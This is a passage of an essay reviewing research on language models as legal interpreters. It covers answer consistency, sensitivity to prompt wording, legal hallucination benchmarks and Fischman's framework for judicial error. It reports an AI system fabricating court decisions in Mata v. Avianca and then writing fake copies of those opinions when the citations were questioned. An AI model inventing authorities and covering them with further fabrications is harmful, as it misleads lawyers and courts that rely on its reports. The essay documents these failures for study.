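A model can give the same answer almost every time to a question that permits several answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study in which researchers asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer, if the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, so testing either model alone would have shown almost no disagreement. The models were giving advice rather than stating what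 the law requires, but the same thing could easily happen with a disputed legal rule.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 500-question test with 2026 models. Several related experiments give some idea of what a repeat might find.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarizes its author's test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The author ran each task 1,000 times. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam, but only 17% to 61% consistent on complex legal analysis. These numbers are not comparable with those of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, because answers in this test counted as consistent only if their reasoning matched as well as their outcome.

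The bar exam questions also needed much shorter answers than the analysis tasks, so the difference in consistency may not be due only to how settled the law was. When the analysis tasks had fewer and shorter parts, consistency rose to between 62% and 92%. Splitting a task into smaller parts does not make the law clearer, so at least some of the inconsistency on the longer tasks probably came from the models.

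Models also vary on questions with known answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions about the contents of contracts, using an answer key. Across repeated runs, 6 of 90 answers changed under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another. These questions are easier than deciding an appeal, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to the law.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions, where each case had one correct answer. One case concerned a 59-year-old veteran who was exempt from a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on all three runs, GPT-5-mini was right on one of three, and GPT-5.4 was right every time.

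Six weeks later, the same prompts gave different results in several of these cases. Opus 4.6 went from 89.7% to 98.5% on a set of rules about spacecraft. A lawyer who reruns a prompt a month later may therefore get a different answer even if no court has ruled in the meantime.

Outside law, some newer models are very consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 models gave the same verdict when asked again to compare the same two responses. The average fell from 94.3% on an easier set of comparisons to 91.1% on a harder one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at almost 98% on both. If legal questions follow the same pattern, repeating the 500-question test with the best current models would show less instability than in 2024. The division among the judges in those 500 cases would be unchanged, so the drop would have to come from the models.

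### Judge Newsom's thirty definitions

At least one federal judge has tried resampling for himself. Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in *United States v. Deleon* (2024) concerned a man who pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, took the money and left within about a minute, without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if anyone "was physically restrained" during a robbery. The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama upheld the increase in his sentence because its precedents applied the increase whenever a robber left the victim no choice but to comply. All three judges thought those precedents were wrong but had to follow them.

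Judge Newsom wrote separately about language models. He knew of no dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained," so he asked ChatGPT and Claude for its ordinary meaning. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer, which, he wrote, "rocked me back on my heels a little bit." So he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, starting a new chat each time.

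The 30 answers varied in length, structure and examples, but as Newsom read them, they all required some tangible force, through either bodily contact or an object such as handcuffs. He gave two reasons not to worry about the differences. First, companies set their chatbots to vary their wording, since most users want some variety. Second, if he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their wording would differ too, but the answers would share a "common core," and that core is the ordinary meaning. Wildly different answers would have made him doubt that the models had a reliable ordinary meaning.

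Newsom's experiment differs considerably from the one on the 500 appeals because he asked for a definition, not a verdict, as he acknowledged in a footnote. A small difference in a definition can still matter in a close case. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and the other six did not. Judge Rosenbaum cites a case from another appeals court in which robbers pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's path, and that court approved the longer sentence. A judge who relied on Claude's definition in that case might have reached a different result depending on which of the ten answers Claude gave.

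The agreement among the 30 answers did not mean the law was settled either. By Judge Rosenbaum's count, at least five federal appeals courts require more than pointing a gun and giving an order, while her court and four others read the guideline more broadly. In her court, the legal answer was the opposite of the one the models' definition suggests, and a lawyer there who knew the precedents could have predicted the outcome with confidence.

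Newsom's analogy also implies that a model's answers should vary about as much as people's do. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, provide a test of this with a different kind of question. They asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. About half of the people estimated what was legally reasonable, and the rest estimated what was ideal. Each model estimated what was reasonable 20 times.

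The models' typical answers were usually within the range of people's answers, but the models' answers varied much less. Most of their answers to the landlord question were exactly 24 hours. On the question of what a city could reasonably charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while people disagreed widely. There were exceptions, such as the question of how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The models varied more than people did on that question, and their median answer was 90 days, compared with 10 days for people.

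In experiments with about 50,000 decisions, Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found far less variation in models than in laypeople and legal professionals. Ten runs of ChatGPT are therefore a poor substitute for ten members of the public. The runs all come from one model with one set of training data, and they can give the same number where people would disagree.

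Newsom also kept his wording the same throughout. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the form of questions about ordinary meaning and found that the models' answers often changed too.

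## Different answers when the question is reworded

Many insurance disputes depend on whether one phrase in a policy covers one event, which makes them convenient for testing the effect of wording. *Prompting from the bench* used 138 short disputes modeled on real policies. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to accessories in or on it, and a minor accident damages his GPS navigation system. The model has to decide whether the policy covers the loss, based on how ordinary English speakers understand the word "accessory."

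The researchers gave 15 models nine versions of every dispute, with the same policy and facts but a different final question. They recorded whichever answer the model gave the higher probability as its first word, so random token sampling did not affect the results. The models had no chance to reason before answering.

The 15 models each judged 138 disputes, producing 2,070 sets of nine verdicts. Both possible verdicts appeared in 2,061 of those sets. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows how often each form produced a different verdict from most of the other forms.

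| Final question | Share of the 2,070 sets in which this form gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
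| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

The figure of 2,061 makes the better models look less consistent than they were, because a set counts as inconsistent if even one of its nine verdicts differs. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all nine forms of the question for only 5 of the 138 disputes, but on at least seven forms for 125 of them. Some of the forms are also confusing, and the researchers concede that people struggle with "disagree that he is not covered" too. Still, when they left out the four forms that caused the most trouble, the verdicts on the other five all matched in only a third of the sets.

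### Scatter and shift

Suppose the word "accessory" leaves Steve's claim open. A competent reader could decide it either way, and might decide differently next week. But the decision should not depend on whether the question contains the word "not." Over many disputes, rewording the question would change roughly as many verdicts from "covered" to "not covered" as the other way, so the overall share of "covered" verdicts would stay about the same.

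Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered differently when the question was reworded. The researchers tested a raw version and a version trained further to follow instructions. They asked each version whether it agreed that the insurance policy covered the loss, and then whether it agreed that the policy did *not* cover the loss. Between the two wordings, the share of "covered" verdicts changed by 44 percentage points in the raw version and 46 in the trained one.

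Chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 44 percentage points. If all 138 disputes were completely open and the model decided each by tossing a fair coin, the share of "covered" verdicts in each form would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/138), or about 4.3 points. The difference between two forms would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so it would exceed 12 points only about one time in 20. The 44-point gap is more than seven standard deviations.

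So the wording pushed the verdicts in one direction, though no rule of insurance law denies coverage because a question is phrased negatively. Legal indeterminacy can explain random variation in the answers, but not systematic shifts when a "not" is added or the options are reordered.

Some recorded reversals could be reasonable. A reader who thinks the policy permits both results might refuse to agree with either statement, since the policy requires neither, and the scoring would count this as a reversal. The people who had earlier judged the same disputes could answer "can't decide," but the models could not. However, the trained Llama model did the opposite and usually agreed with whatever statement it was given. Its 46-point drop means that on at least 46% of the disputes it agreed both that the policy covered the loss and that it did not. Refusing both statements also can't explain the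 reversals on the forms with options A and B, where a reader has to pick one. Across all the models, the minority verdict was much more common when the form listed "covered" first than when it listed "covered" second.

A reader may still be easier to sway when the law leaves the answer open. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite a study of human judges who gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. The sentences may all have been within the range the law allowed. That range would explain how a football result could affect the sentences, but not why they got longer rather than shorter.

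### Models that always give the same verdict

In the plain yes-or-no form, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those gave it on all 138. The researchers compare them to a stopped clock. A lawyer who asked such a model about Steve's GPS a hundred times would get the same answer every time, but the answer would be worthless because the model would have given it for almost any claim. Most people favored coverage in 84 of the disputes, so a model that always finds for the policyholder could look fairly accurate, agreeing with the majority 61% of the time.

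Rewording the question reveals models that give the same answer regardless of the dispute. A model that answers "yes" to every question and always picks option A will reach the verdict "covered" in five of the nine forms and "not covered" in the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model found for the policyholder in all 138 disputes in the plain form, but its nine verdicts split 5 to 4 on 129 of them, so it was probably just repeating a word.

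The model provides no evidence about whether these claims were finely balanced or settled. Applying Argument A to those splits would suggest that nearly every claim in the collection was finely balanced, while a reader who saw only the plain form would conclude that every claim was settled in the policyholder's favor.

### Agreement with ordinary people

An average of about 30 people had judged each dispute, so the researchers could check whether a model gave coverage a higher probability where more people favored it. GPT-4 matched people best, in the plain yes-or-no form. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.60), and it agreed with the majority on 83% of the disputes. Both figures are best cases, because they come from the most favorable of the nine forms and the researchers used people's answers to choose the cutoff between "covered" and "not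 covered." In one of the other forms, the trained Llama 70B gave coverage a higher probability where *fewer* people favored it.

GPT-4 also made some strange mistakes. In one example, a sculptor's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint is not water.

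*Traditional and Computational Canons* takes a more favorable view of similar results. Its author, Eric Martínez, used language from decided American cases and found that leading models predicted ordinary people's consensus about as well as judges did with dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. According to *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-4 matched the lay majority in his study on 78% of all items and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez's standard is whether the model does as well as a court, while the critics think a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about one time in five and gives no reliable warning when it is.

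The comparison with judges is fair, but it does not address rewording. A model that matches the judges on one wording of a question can fail to match them on another.

### Two thousand paraphrases

Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests how sensitive models are to the wording of contract disputes. Arbel and Hoffman had earlier argued that models could help courts interpret contracts, supporting the argument with five disputes and 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute and measured how the models' probabilities for the two possible answers varied. The probabilities changed considerably with the wording across several models and scoring methods.

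A model's probabilities can vary widely without changing its verdict. If they range from 60% to 95% for the insurer, the model finds for the insurer every time. Arbel and Hoffman therefore used Choi's published figures to estimate how often GPT-4.1's verdict flipped. For the five disputes, they estimated that it flipped on at most 1.8%, at most 3.0%, 2% to 9%, 28% to 52%, and 31% to 47% of the paraphrases. They are defending their own proposal, and most of their estimates are ranges because they come from summary statistics.

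If they are right, the instability was concentrated in two of the five disputes. Unsettled law could produce that pattern, but not the shift in Llama 70B. All five disputes came from contested appeals, but some appeals are closer than others, and in a close one small changes of wording might change the verdict in either direction.

There are two reasons for caution, though. First, Choi measured the models' confidence in two ways, and in one dispute the probability of the first word implied that GPT-4.1's verdict flipped at least 28% of the time, while the other measure implied at most 3.5%, even though the law was the same. Second, *Prompting from the bench* points out that the paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially. If a paraphrase turns "sudden damage" into "damage," a different answer may be correct, and it would be a mistake to call the change prompt sensitivity.

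Arbel and Hoffman also reply that people vary more than models do. In another part of Choi's study, people and models answered questions about ordinary meaning, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9.

This comparison does not answer Choi's objection because it measures how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers change with the wording of the question. Someone who is certain that a taco is not a sandwich, however the question is worded, may be far from the average and still be perfectly consistent. A fair comparison would ask the same person several paraphrases of the question, ideally far enough apart for her to forget her earlier answers.

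### Wording that favors one side

Before Judge Newsom asked chatbots about "physically restrained," he had asked them about "landscaping," in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to the wording of his two questions that would reverse the answers. They found some for both, and they warn that a judge could make such changes unintentionally.

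Two examples from a deliberate search cannot show how often a neutral user would run into a reversal. But a lawyer, who is not neutral, can try 50 versions of a question and show the court only the one that produced the answer the lawyer wanted, and neither the judge nor the other side will know about the other 49. Critics call this "prompt shopping." Waldon and colleagues recommend using several models and prompts and recording the settings. They think judges should use models to find arguments they themselves have overlooked rather than ask directly what a legal text means.

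Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, report that models' answers to constitutional questions are highly sensitive to both the prompt and counterarguments. A new prompt may leave the legal question unchanged, but a counterargument adds something to consider, and a judge can reasonably change her mind after hearing a good one. It would be a bad sign if a model changed its answer just as readily after a poor counterargument, so a useful test would include both good and poor ones.

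In constitutional law, rewording a prompt can change the legal question. Asking a model what "the freedom of speech" meant in 1791 is different from asking what the principle protects today, and lawyers disagree about which question a court should ask. Coan and Surden conclude that anyone who uses a model to interpret the Constitution faces much the same theoretical choices as someone who interprets it without one. Different answers to the two prompts may therefore reveal a real gap in the law, namely the lack of a rule about which method of interpretation to use.

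Adding text to a prompt can influence a model's answer even when the text is irrelevant under any theory of interpretation. Harvard Law School describes experiments by Carissa Chen, a graduate student in law and economics, who sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 commercial models. Her 100 questions came from the history of textualist interpretation, which gives statutes their ordinary meaning. In one test, she told the models something like "Red is the best color in the world," and this influenced their answers about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

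The models did converge across different prompts on clear cases, such as whether a car is a vehicle. So irrelevant remarks seem to matter less when a question is easy, and the tomato question may be close as a matter of ordinary usage. But that does not make it legally open, because the Supreme Court settled it for import duties in 1893, and a remark about the color red is no reason to reconsider that ruling.

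### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the way researchers grade answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B," those probabilities may be a poor predictor of the answer it would have chosen. Rewording the prompt can then lower the model's score by changing how it phrases its answers, even if the answers are no worse.

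In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this explanation with seven models, 12 prompt templates and six collections of questions, none of them legal. They scored the answers with conventional methods and then had another language model compare each answer with the correct one. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the models also became much more stable.

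This is good evidence that older studies exaggerated the problem. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because a template can turn some right answers into wrong ones and an equal number of wrong answers into right ones. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers. All 12 templates led to the same grade on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. A developer who wants to rank models can ignore these reversals if they cancel out, but they matter to a policyholder who asks about one claim.

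The objection applies in part to *Prompting from the bench*, which relied on the probability of the first word. The researchers checked this method against the models' written answers and found it more robust than extracting verdicts from the text. They also read all 1,242 of Llama 70B's answers and found only 14 that might not have fit the options, so poor scoring is unlikely to explain a 44-point shift. Hua and colleagues' templates also changed the instructions and answer format but kept the task the same, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a question is rephrased in the negative.

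### Whether people are equally brittle

People are sensitive to wording too, though apparently in fewer ways than models. When people and models sort texts into categories, replacing the category labels makes both less consistent. But typing errors and a reversed list of labels affect people less than they affect models.

This matters for Argument B because a standard that ruled out every reader whose answers changed with the phrasing would probably rule out human judges too. A more reasonable standard would compare how much the answers of models and judges change, and on which questions. The comparison would have to use legal questions, since a person who sorts texts quickly for a small payment may be more careless than a judge.

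### Newer models

The most striking results in *Prompting from the bench* come from old or lightly trained models. Judge Newsom had argued that models could reveal ordinary meaning because they learn from an enormous amount of text. The researchers wanted to test whether learning from text was enough by itself, so they deliberately chose models that, except for GPT-4, had little or no further training. Their results are a good answer to Newsom's argument, but they don't reliably show how the chatbots people use now would behave.

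In a follow-up summarized in the paper, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar insurance disputes with fewer variations in wording. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the rewording affected its answers relatively little, but they still did not correlate well with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models handle questions about language, also describes leading commercial models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though they can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

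If this improvement holds up, much of the earlier sensitivity probably came from the models and not from unclear policies.

Current models also differ in how much rewording affects them. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took questions written by legal experts and rewrote the facts first in the language of a calm layperson, then in that of a distressed one. Only the description of the facts changed, so the experiment resembles someone facing eviction asking a chatbot for help. The phrasing barely affected one of the three leading models but markedly affected another. The effects also varied between areas of law. A rewrite can accidentally drop a relevant fact, but all three models received the same rewrites, so that alone would not explain why one was affected so much less.

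Reasoning before answering does not always solve the problem. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested how 19 models, some of them reasoning models, assess constitutional reasoning in about 196,000 trials. Features with no logical bearing on the reasoning heavily influenced the models, which gave the correct label less than 70% of the time. Some mid-sized models without special training in reasoning did better than GPT-4o and the open-weight reasoning models. Each trial had a correct label, so the models could not have been choosing between two acceptable answers.

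## Invented cases and misstated law

A competent lawyer can defend either side of the Colorado records question, but nobody can seriously dispute that the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1994 and ruled for the state. The existence of a decision is a matter of record, and usually so is its holding. A model that gets one of these facts wrong has hallucinated, meaning it has presented a false statement as fact. Even someone who thinks every case can be decided either way has to accept that these are errors. For example, Duncan Kennedy's argument that two rules of contract law conflict depends on courts having actually adopted both rules.

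The best-known hallucinations appeared in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that relied on decisions no court had issued, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Shaboon v. Egyptair*. Charlotin's public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists at least six of these decisions in the brief. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

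Mik contrasts factual questions, which have one possible answer, with open legal questions, which have no single ground truth. Whether an answer to an open question counts as a hallucination can depend on the reader's expertise and opinions.

### A real case with a disputed reach

One example has elements of both. Westlaw's AI research tool told a user that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* (2023) had found a federal statute on supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison, unconstitutional. The Tenth Circuit had rejected that argument, as anyone who reads the opinion can see.

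The court had to distinguish *United States v. Haymond* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held one application of one subsection of the same statute unconstitutional. Four justices joined the lead opinion, a fifth agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and four dissented. A defense lawyer can argue from the lead opinion's reasoning that other parts of the statute are vulnerable too. A prosecutor can reply that only the fifth justice's narrower reasoning counts. A model that gave one of these readings on one run and the other on the next would not have hallucinated. It would have if it had reported that *Haymond* struck down the whole statute.

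Such borderline cases seem fairly rare. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had a second legal expert review 40 of their labels for misstated holdings. The experts agreed on 95%, and the rest were borderline.

### The 2024 measurements

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure legal hallucinations. They sampled 5,000 published decisions from each level of the federal courts and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions. For nine of their 14 tasks, they could check the answers against existing databases. On these tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time.

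The table shows GPT-4's rates on five of the tasks when the researchers gave it no sample answers.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Who wrote the (majority) opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | not asked |

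GPT-4 always recognized Supreme Court cases because the question included the citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. Random guessing would give the wrong answer to the last question half the time, so GPT-4 did no better than chance on the courts of appeals. All the cases in the first row were real, so a model that said yes to everything would make no errors. GPT-3.5 denied the existence of fewer than 1% of them, but the models also tended to say yes when the researchers asked about fake cases.

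The rates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer, because the researchers counted a refusal as a non-hallucination. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0%. The rate rose to 100% when they first showed it three sample questions with answers, probably because the examples led it to stop refusing.

For the other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, the researchers had no database of correct answers. They asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other, which would mean at least one was false. GPT-4's own statements of the central holding contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases, with 100 cases at each level.

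These figures are lower bounds on how often at least one of two answers was false, although the researchers present them as lower bounds on the hallucination rate. A contradiction rate of 60% means that at least 30% of the individual answers were false, and the true share could be much higher.

The method works because a court either held something or did not. It would fail on the Colorado question, where two opposite verdicts may both be legally acceptable.

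### Legal research tools

By 2024 the main legal publishers were selling tools that search a legal database and add the documents they find to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the marketing promised citations free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions registered publicly in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

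Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to about 42% and Practical Law to about 20%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

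Many of the mistakes involved real cases. Westlaw's tool several times gave the opposite of what a court had held. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer would have to read the opinions to catch these errors, because checking that the cited cases exist would not reveal any of them.

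### Current models

Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. At that rate, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation, if the errors were independent. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, than GPT-3.5 did.

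The best models of late 2026 probably do much better. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited existed. The best models almost never invented one, even without a search tool. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Some small open-weight models still invented around 20% of the sections they cited, mainly because they rarely or never used the tool. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a similar improvement outside law.

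Chen (2026) reports much worse results in *LegalCiteBench*, which tested 21 models without search on American case law. Even the best model scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the right citation, and 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on these tasks. A real but incorrect case could also count as misleading, so the rate of invented cases may be lower. Remembering which of a vast number of decisions supports a particular point is also harder than citing a section that exists.

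No free database contains every American decision, so a failed lookup does not prove that a case was invented. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a large free database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) concludes that researchers should not report the share of failed lookups as a hallucination rate.

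### Invented citations in court

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues had reported steady growth in June, but the newer figures suggest that the trend has reversed.

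The database covers only incidents that a court discusses in a decision that Charlotin can find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and that most rulings by state trial courts never reach the big databases. Some of the decline could also come from judges who no longer write about a familiar problem. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many filings people prepare with AI.

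Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 such errors. The company classed 53% as nonexistent cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real ones and 20% as false quotations. Misdescriptions are harder to spot, so their true share is probably larger.

### When an invention makes settled law look open

A dissent is one of the usual signs that a case was hard, and models have invented dissents. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. When they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it had never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year for 53% of them. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but often only because it answered that the case or the judge did not exist. A lawyer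 who relied on GPT-4's answers would have believed that judges disagreed when they had not.

An invented precedent can also make a model's verdicts inconsistent. In *Robers v. United States* (2014), a borrower had to repay a bank for a fraudulent loan, minus "any part of the property returned." The Supreme Court held that the house securing the loan did not count as returned property when the bank took it, because the property the bank lost was the money. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, it gave the opposite holding for *Robers*.

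Suppose a lawyer asks a model this question 20 times. In 12 runs it applies *Robers* correctly, and in 8 it cites an invented later decision that overrules *Robers*. The verdicts split 12 to 8, as GPT-4o's did on the Colorado question. Both sets of answers could be well reasoned, since the borrower would win if the later decision existed. Once the lawyer finds that it doesn't exist and discards the 8 runs that depend on it, the remaining verdicts are unanimous. Anyone who uses split verdicts as evidence of unsettled law therefore has to check the cited authorities first.

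*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that invented authorities have also turned up in judges' own orders. This may make invented cases harder to detect, because a lawyer who searches for one by name may find it in a genuine court document.

A legal claim can be correct even if the citation given for it is invented. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose brief, written with Claude, contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the motion. Charlotin told the reporter that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

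### When a repeated falsehood looks like settled law

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the false one with probability p. Two independent runs will contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% whether the model is wrong 10% or 90% of the time. A model that is always wrong never contradicts itself, so it looks as reliable as one that is always right.

Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses mistakes that a model repeats consistently. When they asked about the later history of Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers only 8% of the time, largely because it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there, even though the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

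Liu and colleagues' work shows how often consistent answers can be false. They checked 300 of the earlier study's answers about central holdings, one per case, giving preference to answers that had not contradicted a second run, of which there were 115. They could confirm only 42 of the 300 as correct. Even if all 42 were among the 115, the other 73 consistent answers, or 63%, were false.

Changes in the law are a likely source of such mistakes. In a trial run before their main test, Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI still presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The tool cited a real decision that no court had overturned but that described the old standard. Courts had applied that standard for three decades, so a model's training data may contain far more text that treats it as law than reports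 its end. A model trained on such data could easily give the outdated answer on every run.

Asking the model to confirm its citations may not help. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases in *Mata*, the lawyers produced what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more invented citations.

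## How inconsistency, indeterminacy and error are related

Citing a decision that no court issued is an error on any theory of law. Errors in verdicts are harder to identify, because a verdict can be wrong only if the law required the opposite one, and legal theorists disagree about how often the law requires a particular verdict. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) shows how much we can learn about judges' errors without settling that disagreement. Fischman wrote about human judges, but his method also applies to language models and gives more precise results for them.

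### Three rates

Fischman imagines a set of cases that a court could assign to any of its judges. Each case has two possible outcomes, such as granting or denying a claim. He defines three rates:

- *Inconsistency* is the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently.
- *Indeterminacy* is the proportion of cases in which the law does not require a unique result.
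- *Error* is the proportion of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires.

If two judges would decide a case differently, either the law leaves the case open or one of them is wrong. Either can also be true when they agree, since two judges can make the same choice in an open case or the same mistake in a settled one.

Inconsistency can be a problem even if no judge errs. People can't plan around a rule if the result depends on which judge they get, and two people with identical claims may be treated differently. Justice Brandeis of the Supreme Court wrote in 1932 that it may matter more for a rule to be settled than for it to be settled right.

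### What decision rates reveal

Inconsistency depends only on what judges do, but it is often hard to measure. In many courts a single judge decides each case, and nobody sees how a colleague would have decided it. Researchers usually know only how often each judge decides each way. If two judges each find for the plaintiff half the time, they might agree on every case, disagree on every case, or both be deciding at random.

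The rates do set limits on disagreement, however. Suppose one judge grants a proportion p of claims and another grants a proportion q. They disagree least, on |p − q| of the cases, if the more lenient judge grants every claim that the stricter one would grant. They disagree most if the claims they grant overlap as little as possible. If p + q is no more than 1, there need be no overlap, and they disagree on p + q of the cases. If p + q is more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable, and they disagree on at most 2 − p − q of the cases.

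Fischman checks these limits on the Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the same cases. A standard database classed 29% of Justice Thomas's votes and 62% of Justice Ginsburg's as liberal in the terms from 2000 to 2009. Those two rates imply only that the justices disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases. The true figure was 41%, close to the minimum because Thomas cast a liberal vote and Ginsburg a conservative one in only 4% of cases.

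Fischman then imagines a court of seven judges, who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. The minimum inconsistency is 21%, which is the average difference in grant rates across all 21 pairs of judges. The maximum is 50.5%, which would occur if the grants were spread as evenly as possible across claims, so that each claim won before two or three of the seven judges.

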